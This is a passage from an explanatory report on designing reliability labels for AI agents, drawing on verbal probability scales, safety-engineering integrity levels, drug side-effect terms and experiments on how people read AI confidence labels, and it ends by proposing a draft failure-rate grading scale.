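The membership-function method also uses the lowest and highest values. It assumes that a word fits some numbers better than others. If a person's lowest, best and highest values for a word are *L*, *B* and *U*, the word's fit to a number *x* is:

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x-L}{B-L} & L\le x\le B\\[2ex] \dfrac{U-x}{U-B} & B< x\le U\\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

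The fit is 1 at the best value and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end of the range. For example, a manager might think "reliable" means 70–95%, and ideally 85%, while "highly reliable" means 85–100%, and ideally 95%. For a success rate of 92%, "reliable" has a fit of 0.3 and "highly reliable" has a fit of 0.7. Both have a fit of 0.5 at 90%, so this manager's cut point is 90%. The researchers averaged the fits over all participants and put the group's cut point where the averages cross.

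| Term | IPCC | Peak-value method | Membership-function method |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The new bands matched British and Australian readers' estimates better than the IPCC's ranges did, even though the readers could look up the IPCC's definitions and had never seen the new bands. The advantage may be larger than Ho and colleagues' text suggests, because the text reports that 40–43% of estimates fell inside the new bands, while their results table gives 41–50%. The new bands are slightly wider, averaging 25 percentage points against 22, but that difference is too small to explain the result.

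The case against the American intelligence scale is weaker. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each multiple of 10%, from 0% to 100%, could replace each of eight phrases. They derived two sets of bands from these ratings, one using peak values and the other using membership functions, and tested both on 27 British analysts. On average, the membership-function bands contained 79% of their readings, compared with 58% for the peak-value bands, 56% for British Defence Intelligence's own scale and 53% for the American scale.

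Ho and colleagues' detailed results show where the American scale lost.

| Phrase | American band | British analysts inside it | Membership-function band | British analysts inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95–99% | 12% | 90–100% | 96% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 79% | 80–90% | 75% |
| probably | 55–80% | 84% | 50–80% | 68% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 63% | 20–40% | 63% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 80% | 10–20% | 76% |
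| remote chance | 1–5% | 0% | 0–10% | 76% |

The American bands did at least as well for every phrase except the two at the ends. When the researchers dropped those two phrases, the American bands contained 81% of readings, compared with 78–79% for the new ones.

The rating task may also have exaggerated the problem at the ends. If the British analysts rated only multiples of 10%, as the Canadians did, they had no option between 1% and 5% or between 95% and 99%. Their answers could fall in those bands only if two neighbouring numbers tied for best and the researchers averaged them. The scores also seem to depend on how the researchers treated cut points, since the new band for "probably" (50–80%) scored lower than the American one (55–80%) despite containing all of it. The researchers presumably counted an answer of exactly 80% as inside the American band but outside the new one.

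A vendor that wants its labels to match readers' usage would have to survey its own customers about the words it plans to use. Ho and colleagues stress that no set of bands is universal, because the results depend on the number of terms, the method and the subject. Even a perfect survey would only show what customers think "highly reliable" means, not whether an agent with that label is good enough for them.

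### Cut points that follow the decision

Suppose an employee can review each task for $2 and catch every failure, and an undetected failure costs the deployer $100. Without review, failures cost an average of $100 × *f* per task, where *f* is the agent's failure rate, so skipping review is cheaper only when *f* is below 2%.

This deployer can't decide from a label that covers failure rates of 1–10%, because that range includes rates on both sides of the threshold. The avoidable cost of a wrong choice is the difference in cost between the two options.

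| True failure rate | Unattended | Reviewed | Wrong choice | Avoidable cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $2 | review | $1 |
| 10% | $10 | $2 | unattended use | $8 |

If the deployer knows only the band, review is the cautious choice because it wastes at most $1 per task, while unattended use could waste $8. But over 10,000 tasks, reviewing an agent that fails 1% of the time wastes $10,000. That agent's vendor also gains nothing from building a better product than a competitor whose agent fails 9% of the time, because both agents have the same label.

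The vendor could solve the problem for this deployer by moving the cut point to 2%, but other deployers would need a different cut point. In the hypothetical cases below, review always costs $2, but the cost of a failure differs.

| Task | Cost of an undetected failure | Decision threshold | Does a band of 1–10% settle the choice? | Best choice if the agent fails 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
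| Paying suppliers | $1,000 | 0.2% | yes, review | review |
| Issuing refunds | $100 | 2% | no | review |
| Booking appointments | $40 | 5% | no | unattended |
| Sorting emails | $10 | 20% | yes, unattended | unattended |

A cut point at 2% would leave the appointment business with a band of 2–10%, which still includes its threshold. If the vendor added a cut point for every customer, the scale would become about as fine as the percentages it was meant to replace. This is the strongest argument for publishing the failure rate. Each of these deployers could make the right choice if it knew the rate was 4% for its own kind of task, and the vendor wouldn't need to know its costs.

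A single deployer's threshold can also change. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, review prevents an average loss of $80 per failure instead of $100, and the refund business's threshold rises to 2.5%. Now suppose reviewers catch every failure, but the business can also buy an automatic check that costs $0.30 per task and catches half of all failures. Using the check costs an average of $0.30 + $50 × *f* per task. Unattended use is then cheapest below a failure rate of 0.6%, the automatic check from 0.6% to 3.4%, and employee review above that, so the old cut point at 2% no longer separates any two choices.

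Even with a published failure rate, a deployer may be unsure which choice is right. An agent that fails ten of 500 test requests has a measured failure rate of 2%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. A wrong choice costs little when the true rate is near the threshold. If the true rate were 3%, leaving the agent unattended would cost the refund business only $1 more per task than reviewing its work.

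Bands based on decisions work best inside one organisation, because a vendor that doesn't know its customers' costs can't set them. A retailer that knows its own costs could tell its branches to review any agent with a failure rate above 2% and leave the others alone. It would then have one category for each choice and could name each category after the action, such as "review every refund".

### What coarse categories lose

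In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much information categories discard. They used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. They calculated the forecasters' Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a higher score means less accuracy), then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated the scores again.

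| Categories | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the official American cut points | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, as in low, medium and high | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. Their percentage increases are so large partly because their original errors were small and because a few questions pull the averages up. Their median increases were 2%, 10%, 55% and 142%.

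With the official American categories, the loss for forecasters as a whole was consistent but below 1%. Labels with three grades are much harder to defend. The position of the cut points also mattered a great deal for superforecasters. Their average loss was 40% with seven equal bands, which put everything above about 86% into one category. It fell to 6% with the official scale, which also has seven bands but narrower ones at the ends. Vendors mostly want to sell agents with high success rates, so a scale for agents needs its narrowest bands near the top.

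The Brier score may understate what a deployer loses. If the refund agent's true success rate is 92%, replacing it with the band's midpoint of 87.5% raises the expected Brier score from 0.0736 to 0.0756, only about 3%. But a manager who relies on the midpoint will expect 56% too many failures. Averaging over many forecasts also hides the $8 a task lost by the deployer whose threshold falls inside a band.

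Coarse categories cause more errors when a label combines two of them. Many organisations use risk matrices, which sort hazards by frequency and severity and assign a priority to each combination. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk.

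A vendor that rates an agent's failure rate and cost per failure separately, then combines the ratings, can give the riskier agent the safer label. Suppose the vendor calls a failure rate "low" below 5% and a cost "low" below $100. An agent that fails on 4% of tasks at $90 per failure is low on both, so the vendor rates it "low risk". Another agent fails on 6% of tasks at $10 per failure, and the vendor rates it "medium risk" because its failure rate is above the cutoff. But the "low risk" agent loses an average of $3.60 per task, while the "medium risk" agent loses $0.60.

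Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because the ratings can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Some agents probably fit this pattern, such as a refund agent that often pays late and very occasionally pays a fraudster. Organisations don't reliably notice such faults in their own matrices. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review had matrices in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

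### How many categories, and whether they should overlap

More categories preserve more information only if the evidence is precise enough to support them and readers can use them. For each question, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal categories that caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy in the typical forecast. The average was about six, though 42% of questions needed more than seven. When they repeated the analysis for individuals, the average superforecaster needed about 11. These figures describe human judgement about politics, so they don't show how finely a vendor can divide measured success rates. That depends mostly on how many tests the vendor has run. If an agent succeeds on 92% of 500 test requests, the plausible range for its true success rate is about five points wide, so placing it in a narrower band would often be guesswork.

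Readers may also not distinguish between extra labels. Ho and colleagues found that the Canadian analysts gave "very likely" and "almost certainly" practically the same meaning, and did the same with "remote chance" and "very unlikely". If deployers read "highly reliable" and "extremely reliable" as the same, a vendor who separates them at 99% will need to print the numbers to make the distinction clear.

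The bands should cover every possible success rate. The Defence Intelligence scale that Ho and colleagues studied had no term for probabilities between 85% and 90%. A vendor whose scale had the same gap would have no label for an agent that succeeds 87% of the time. The bands also need a rule for which one includes a rate on the boundary, such as "80% to just under 95%".

In overlapping bands like the IPCC's, each label means "at least" some rate, with no maximum. Such bands still have a practical advantage when test results are uncertain. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 94% and the top label starts at 95%. The agent has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 95% or more by luck on a 500-request test. A vendor who ran the test three times and reported only the best result would earn the top label about half the time.

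The vendor could prevent most of these errors by awarding a label only if the whole plausible range is above the label's minimum. The 94% agent would then have less than a one-in-40 chance of getting the top label in any one evaluation. Under this rule, more testing can also help an agent qualify. Of the two agents that scored 92%, the one with 500 tests has a range of 89–94% and would qualify for an "at least 85%" label, while the one with 50 tests would not because its range is 81–97%.

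### A ladder of tested properties

MLCommons has proposed a different kind of category for agents. In 2025, it asked its community which evaluations they would need before approving the launch of an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. Thirty-four organisations attended a summit on the subject (MLCommons, 2025). That December, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) presented a prototype with six levels.

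| Level | Name | What the tests are meant to establish |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Research Grade | Research suggests that the agent may be able to do the task |
| R1 | Capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2 | Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3 | Confidential, Controlled and Robust | It protects confidential information, acts at the user's direction and copes with unusual circumstances |
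| R4 | Secure | It resists attack and misuse |
| R5 | Reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully |

An agent is tested separately for each task and must pass one level of the ladder before it is tested on the next, though the three properties at R3 can be tested in parallel. McGregor and colleagues call R5 a catch-all for properties that the earlier levels leave out, such as explaining actions and being predictable. "Reliable" therefore means that an agent has met every requirement on the ladder for a task, not that it has reached a particular success rate.

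No agent had reached R1 when McGregor and colleagues published the ladder. They reviewed research benchmarks for four tasks. For airline booking, retail orders and mobile phone support, they judged agents' pass^4 scores (success in four consecutive attempts) too low to justify building an R1 test. They thought agents might perform well enough at running a simulated vending machine but wanted a closer look.

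No R1 test existed, so these agents hadn't failed one. The finding also reflects the agents of late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. MLCommons doesn't appear to have published a later version of the ladder. It did release an agentic benchmark in July 2026, but according to Zhaozhuo Xu of the software company Workato, that benchmark measures how quickly computing systems can run models for agents, subject to accuracy checks.

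The ladder has no published numerical pass mark either. McGregor and colleagues refer to reliability thresholds, but their main text doesn't give any. MLCommons illustrates the ladder with invented agents that manage stock for a small shop. One scores 90% at the "Capable" level and moves on to the next test, while another scores 54% and does not, so the pass mark could be anywhere between those scores. The weaker agent had scored 95% on the research benchmark because its developers had tuned it to that benchmark. The ladder requires a separate test at R1 because of this kind of tuning.

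"Capable" would be easy to misread, because people usually call an employee capable when they can trust that person with the job. On the ladder, the label describes performance only in usual circumstances, so a "Capable" refund agent might still reveal a customer's address or pay anyone who tells it a clever story. If the 90% in MLCommons' illustration is a success rate, the agent also fails one task in ten. For a business where a review costs $2 and a failure costs $100, leaving the agent unattended would cost $8 more per task than reviewing its work.

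Buyers could also take "capable" to mean that the agent can do the task, though not necessarily every time. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that every model tested was substantially more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts than to succeed in all of them. McGregor and colleagues use four consecutive successes, which suggests that they want the stricter meaning, but buyers can't tell that from the word alone.

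The other names have similar problems. "Research Grade" is the lowest level, but buyers may read it as a mark of quality, as it is for laboratory chemicals. An agent that stops at R1 may be insecure, or nobody may have tested its security yet. These misreadings are predictions, because no published experiment appears to have tested how buyers understand the levels.

McGregor and colleagues intend deployers to use the ladder before their own tests, not in place of them. They argue that a buyer facing many agents can't afford to test them all and might spend its budget on the wrong ones. A shared benchmark would remove the agents that can't do the basic task, leaving a few for the buyer to test against its own systems and risks. In the stock-management illustration, only one of four agents passes the "Capable" test, so the shopkeeper has just one to try. The benchmark's developers also save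 effort, because they don't need to test the security of an agent that can't do its job.

This is a reasonable use for a coarse grade because the buyer will still test the agents on the list. However, the buyer won't test an agent that was wrongly left off. If the pass mark were 90%, an agent that sorts emails correctly 85% of the time would be excluded, although a deployer with a 20% threshold could profitably leave it unattended. The ladder's fixed order can also hide useful agents. In another of McGregor and colleagues' invented examples, a car-sales agent is capable, bounded and controlled, but it sometimes reveals the lowest price the dealer would accept. Some dealers might still want to try it, since a manager has to approve every sale.

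MLCommons' illustration shows each agent's percentage at every level it has attempted, including those it failed. If MLCommons does the same in the real ladder and explains what the percentages measure, buyers could apply their own pass marks when drawing up the shortlist.

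## Words for rare failures

The strongest term on the American intelligence scale, "almost certain", covers probabilities of 95–99%. If a vendor borrowed the scale, an agent that fails once in 20 tasks would have the same label as one that fails once in 100, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 would have no label at all. The IPCC's "virtually certain" goes up to 100%, but it covers failure rates of both one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A company that pays a million invoices and loses $300 on each mistake would lose $300,000 at the first rate and $3,000 at the second.

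Forecasters can manage without finer terms because they rarely have the evidence to tell 99.9% from 99.999%. Safety engineers and drug regulators routinely deal with such rates and have their own scales for them.

### Bands that rise by factors of ten

A deployer's losses are proportional to the failure rate, so what matters about a band is how many times its highest failure rate exceeds its lowest. Suppose a label covers failure rates from *a* to *b*, and a manager has to plan with a single number. Her safest choice is $\sqrt{ab}$, because the true rate can then differ from her number, in either direction, by a factor of at most

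$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{ab}}=\frac{\sqrt{ab}}{a}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}$$

For a band from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a deployer would plan for about one failure in 316 tasks, and the true rate could be at most 3.2 times higher or lower. The same limit applies to any band whose top is ten times its bottom, but not to bands of equal width. If each band covered five percentage points, every agent with a failure rate below 5% would share a label, however rarely it failed.

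Bands that each span a factor of two would be more informative than bands that span a factor of ten, but a vendor would need 14 of them instead of four to cover rates from one in 10 to one in 100,000. Cut points at one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 are also easy to remember. But a deployer's threshold will often fall inside such a wide band, so the vendor should still publish the measured rate.

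### Aircraft, safety systems and weapons

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes one way for manufacturers of large aircraft to comply with a federal safety rule. It has four terms for how often a failure may occur, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The numbers it gives are all approximate.

| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
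|---|---|---|
| probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | minor, such as slightly more work for the crew |
| remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | major, such as a significant loss of safety margin |
| extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people |
| extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |

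The boundaries between these bands are factors of 100 apart. The FAA also defines each term by what would happen over the life of an aircraft or a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A failure with a probability of one in a million per hour would happen about 60 times in the fleet, but most aircraft would never have it, which fits the definition of "remote". An "extremely remote" failure, with a probability of one in 20 million per hour, would happen about three times. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have a 6% chance of ever happening in the fleet.

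No manufacturer can test for a failure that rare, since a billion flight hours would take one aircraft 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability that several parts fail together. The FAA treats a low enough probability as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. It also expects manufacturers to consider whether one cause could disable several parts at once, and to show that no single failure would be catastrophic.

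IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, uses numbered safety integrity levels (SILs) instead of adjectives. The levels cover only dangerous failures, such as a chemical plant's automatic shutdown not working when needed. The unit for measuring these failures depends on how often the system has to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
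|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The failure probability for a safety integrity level (SIL) means little unless it is given per demand or per hour. Rabanser and colleagues summarise SIL 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, without saying which they mean. That limit would be ten times stricter than SIL 4 requires if it were per demand, but would be enough only for SIL 1 if it were per hour.

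Engineers consider the severity of a failure when they choose the level. Suppose a plant would overheat dangerously once a year without the shutdown, and its owner will tolerate an explosion at most once in 2,000 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, so it needs SIL 3. If an explosion would kill more people, the owner would tolerate it less often, and the shutdown might need SIL 4.

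The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), combines a probability term with a severity term to give a risk level. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the standard requires programmes to assess hazards from AI and autonomous systems.

| Term | Example probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequent | 1 in 10 or more | high | high | serious | medium |
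| probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | high | high | serious | medium |
| occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | high | serious | medium | low |
| remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | serious | medium | medium | low |
| improbable | below 1 in a million | medium | medium | medium | low |

The cost limits for the severity classes also rise by factors of ten. A "negligible" accident costs less than $100,000, a "marginal" one less than $1 million and a "critical" one less than $10 million. Anything more costly is "catastrophic", as is any death. The probabilities come from an optional appendix that doesn't specify whether they apply to the life of one item, a missile firing, a flight hour, a mile driven or some other unit, but each programme must document the numbers it uses.

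"Remote" covers probabilities from one in 1,000 down to one in a million, apparently because five terms were too few to reach one in a million if each covered only a factor of ten. A hazard that kills someone once in 2,000 missile firings therefore gets the same "serious" rating as one that kills someone once in 900,000.

The same words mean very different things on these scales. "Probable" means 55–80% to an American intelligence analyst, 1–10% in the military example, and at most about 0.1% per flight hour to an aircraft engineer. These differences do little harm within each field because the people who use the term have its definition and the analysis behind it in front of them. In aviation, a regulator also checks that analysis before the aircraft carries passengers, who never need to know what "extremely remote" means. Someone buying an agent from a product page has no definition, no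 analysis and no regulator checking the claim.

### What patients understand by "rare"

The European terms for how often drug side effects occur also stand for frequency bands that increase by factors of ten, but patients read these terms in the leaflet that comes with the medicine. An international working group proposed the bands in 1995, and the European Commission recommended the five terms in 1998. Webster, Weinman and Rubin note in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (2017) that the terms had no empirical basis.

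*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials that compared these terms with numbers. Two of the trials came from *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2003). The last column shows how much higher people's estimates were, on average, when they read the word instead of a number.

| Term | Share of patients affected | Increase in estimate, in percentage points |
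|---|---|---|
| very common | at least 1 in 10 | 32 |
| common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 |
| uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 |
| rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| very rare | below 1 in 10,000 | not calculated |

The errors are largest, relative to the true rate, for the rarest effects. Knapp, Raynor and Berry ran one of the ten trials, *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (2004), with 120 heart patients in Leeds who were taking statins. Some read about constipation, described either as "common" or as affecting 2.5% of patients. Others read about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, described either as "rare" or as affecting 0.04%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average estimates.

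| Side effect | True rate | Estimate from the word | Estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of 450. Those who read the number did much better, but their average estimate was still about 50 times too high. Büchter and colleagues suggest that these patients may have thought their own risk was higher than other people's.

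Although a few very high answers may have pulled up these averages, typical readers also overestimated in Webster and colleagues' survey of 1,003 adults in England. Participants estimated how many of 10,000 people taking a drug would have a side effect. For mild effects, 62–77% of the answers for each low-risk term were between 11 and 1,000, even though "rare" officially means at most ten people and "very rare" means less than one.

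The survey also suggests that people don't distinguish five levels. For mild effects, 84% took "very common" to mean more than one in 10, and 81% thought the same of "common". The low-risk terms formed a second group, with nearly identical answers. Phrases built on "likely" and "chance" fell into the same two groups, and adding the term "extremely rare" didn't create a third. Webster and colleagues conclude that people hear only "likely" or "not likely". Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which people's estimates averaged 9.9% even for "almost never" and 7.5% for "rarely". They doubt that any word can convey the frequency of rare effects.

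If deployers read failure rates this way, a careful vendor would lose by using these words. Suppose overpayments happen once in 2,000 refunds and cost $100 each, and an employee can check a refund for $2. A manager who takes "overpayments are rare" to mean 18% would have every refund checked. Over 10,000 refunds, she would spend $20,000 to prevent five overpayments totaling $500. Similarly, patients in the trials who read words were less willing to take the medicine than those who read numbers. However, most of these patients were judging imaginary prescriptions, and a manager who keeps accounts would eventually notice how few overpayments her staff find.

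### When a word distorts the number beside it

European guidance now recommends printing the word and number together, as in "common (up to 1 in 10 people)". Knapp, Gardner and Woolf tested this format on visitors to a cancer charity's website in a trial published in 2016. According to ISRCTN's *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words*, participants read about five side effects of the cancer drug Taxol, with either a number alone or a number and a word, and then estimated how often each occurs. Yang and colleagues report that the 339 participants gave higher estimates for all five effects when the word was included, and that four of the differences were statistically significant.

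This seems to contradict Mandel and Irwin's intelligence experiment, where readers did equally well whether they saw "likely" beside its band or the band alone. The effect may depend on how far the word's ordinary meaning is from the number. Readers may average the two, much as the students in Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox's experiment seemed to average a word's meaning with the base rate.

Suppose the word has a weight of 10% in that average. People commonly take "likely" to mean about 75%, which is also the middle of NATO's 60–90% band, so the word doesn't change the reader's estimate. The statin patients took "common" to mean about 34%, which would raise the estimate for a 2.5% rate to 5.7%. They took "rare" to mean 18%, which would raise the estimate for a 0.04% rate to 1.8%, about 46 times the actual rate.

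This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The two studies also differed in other ways. "Up to 1 in 10" has no lower limit, so it leaves more room for the word to influence the reader than "60–90%" does. Visitors to a cancer website may also have been thinking about their own treatment. In the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015), Knapp acknowledges that the website study was a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online. *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects*, an earlier experiment with 134 people by Knapp, Gardner and colleagues, suggested that adding a word might even help when side effects are infrequent.

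The evidence against combining words and numbers is limited, but a vendor gains little by adding a word. "Highly reliable" beside a success rate of 80–95% is probably harmless because many readers would take the phrase to mean a similar number anyway. "Rarely" beside "1 in 5,000" could make a good agent look worse. A code such as SIL 3 avoids this problem because it has no everyday meaning as a frequency. But it needs an explanation, because readers can't tell from the code whether a higher number is better. SIL 4 is the strictest level in IEC 61508, while severity category 1 is the worst in MIL-STD-882E.

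### A draft scale for agents

For most agents, the natural unit for failure rates is one task of a stated kind, because deployers pay for reviews and mistakes by the task. The scale below is a proposal that nobody has tested on readers. The digit in each grade is the number of zeros in its limit, so F3 means fewer than one failure in 1,000 tasks.

| Grade | Failure rate per task | Failures in 10,000 tasks | Evidence that could support it |
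|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 1 in 10 or more | 1,000 or more | an ordinary benchmark |
| F1 | 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | 100–999 | a few hundred realistic test tasks |
| F2 | 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | 10–99 | a few thousand test tasks |
| F3 | 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | 1–9 | tens of thousands of tasks, probably from live use |
| F4 | below 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 | pooled records from many deployers, or independent safeguards |

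Current tests could support F0 and F1. They could also support F2 for narrow tasks that a vendor can run and grade automatically. The most successful agent in Princeton's reliability tests failed on 20% of tasks, which is F0. An agent with a simpler job, such as processing returns, could do much better.

Each grade also needs a severity class. The military classes are too coarse for a shop, where almost every mistake would be "negligible". A vendor could use losses of under $10, $10–100, $100–1,000, and over $1,000 or impossible to undo, with a separate grade for each. Multiplying the top of the failure band by the top of the severity class gives the deployer a cautious estimate of the cost of failures per task. For an F3 agent whose failures cost up to $1,000, the estimate is $1 per task, so a $2 review of each task would cost more than it saves.

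Suppose the refund agent handles 500 simple returns in testing and makes nine late payments, each costing under $10, and one $50 overpayment. The true rate of late payments is probably between 0.8% and 3.4%, which is F1. The overpayment suggests a rate of 0.2%, or F2, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, so a careful vendor would award only F1.

The agent never paid a fraudster in these tests, but the true rate could still be about 0.7%. That rate would earn a grade of F2, even though the shop could lose an average of $7 per refund if each fraud cost $1,000. The most harmful kinds of failure need the strictest grades and are also the hardest to observe in tests.

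Live use can provide more evidence, though mainly to the vendor. A shop that processes 10,000 refunds a year would see a one-in-50,000 failure about once every five years. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would see about 200 a year. The vendor could pool their records to support F3 or F4 if the shops' tasks are similar and the agent hasn't changed in the meantime.

Safeguards outside the agent could also make F4 achievable. If the agent attempts an overpayment once in 500 refunds and a separate check misses one in 100 of those, only one refund in 50,000 is overpaid. This calculation fails if the agent and the check make the same mistakes, which is why aircraft engineers look for common causes. Making overpayment impossible is safer still. *MIL-STD-882E* has a sixth probability level, "eliminated", which training and warnings cannot achieve. A payment system that rejects any refund above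 the purchase price would qualify, but telling the agent never to issue one would not, because that is only a warning.

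## How people and language models read confidence labels on AI

The evidence so far comes mostly from forecasts, medicines and machinery. Experiments on AI are more recent, and most of them test confidence labels rather than reliability labels. A confidence label describes one answer or action, as when the refund agent reports that it is 60% sure it handled a particular complaint correctly. A reliability label describes performance over many tasks. The shop's manager could use confidence labels to decide which refunds to check, and a reliability label to decide whether the agent needs checking at all.

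An AI system's average error rate can be well known even when nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of. It would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers, and would answer fewer than 400 out of 1,000 questions. Reliability labels describe a system's average performance, while confidence labels describe single answers, so findings about how people read confidence labels apply only partly to reliability labels.

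### What people think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. They interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for a chatbot that marked its answers about a medicine with "high" or "low" confidence, or with 85% or 30%. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence differently. The table applies their interpretations to the refund agent.

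| What a reader takes "85% confidence" to mean | What the manager would then expect |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | 15 wrong decisions in every 100 like this one |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Part of this decision is wrong, such as the amount |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites | The decision mostly follows the written refund policy, even if the policy is out of date |
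| The AI has already checked its answer | No employee needs to check it again |

Several interviewees switched between meanings within one interview. Most preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone which of these things it measures. A sample of eight young people is enough to show that the different meanings exist, but not how common each one is.

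Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. Most preferred to look for other information online or read the chatbot's sources. They may not have trusted the ratings, or may not have thought to ask for one.

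### High and low labels in an experiment with 5,151 people

In the experiment, each participant saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator and some had only icons for the chatbot's sources. The others expressed high or low confidence in one of four ways:

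- a label reading "high" or "low"
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, a difference of less than 4% of the scale's range. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this difference depended on the format, so 85% and 30% apparently affected people about as little as "high" and "low" did.

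Each effect size below is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | accuracy | 0.17 |
| Right or wrong answer, before participants knew which it was | accuracy | 0.16 |
| Confidence label or percentage | trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons or percentage | trust | 0.16 |
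| Right or wrong answer, after participants knew which it was | trust | 1.94 |

People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label than with a percentage, but this doesn't show that they understood the label better. The average trust for each format combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. A good indicator should raise trust in the first group and lower it in the second, which could leave the average unchanged.

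Confidence labels can probably matter more than they did in this experiment, because participants saw one static screenshot and had nothing to decide, which gave them little reason to think about the indicator. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between topic and confidence in the accuracy ratings, although they suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions.

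Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. This makes sense for a confidence label, because the odds that an answer is right don't matter to someone who already knows whether it is. A reliability label should stay useful, because it also describes future tasks. If the refund agent had settled 460 of 500 test requests correctly and then failed on one more, its success rate would fall only from 92% to 91.8%.

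People may not treat a single failure so calmly. Participants who learned that the answer was wrong lowered their trust by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale. They had no test results to weigh against the mistake, so a manager who knew about the 500 tests might react less strongly.

Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence (0.57 points compared with 0.41). Warren and colleagues think a confident mistake is especially damaging because it breaks an expectation that the indicator created, and they suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But people who start with more trust also have more trust to lose, and a cautious reliability label also leads to needless reviews.

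### Overestimating AI and underestimating a word

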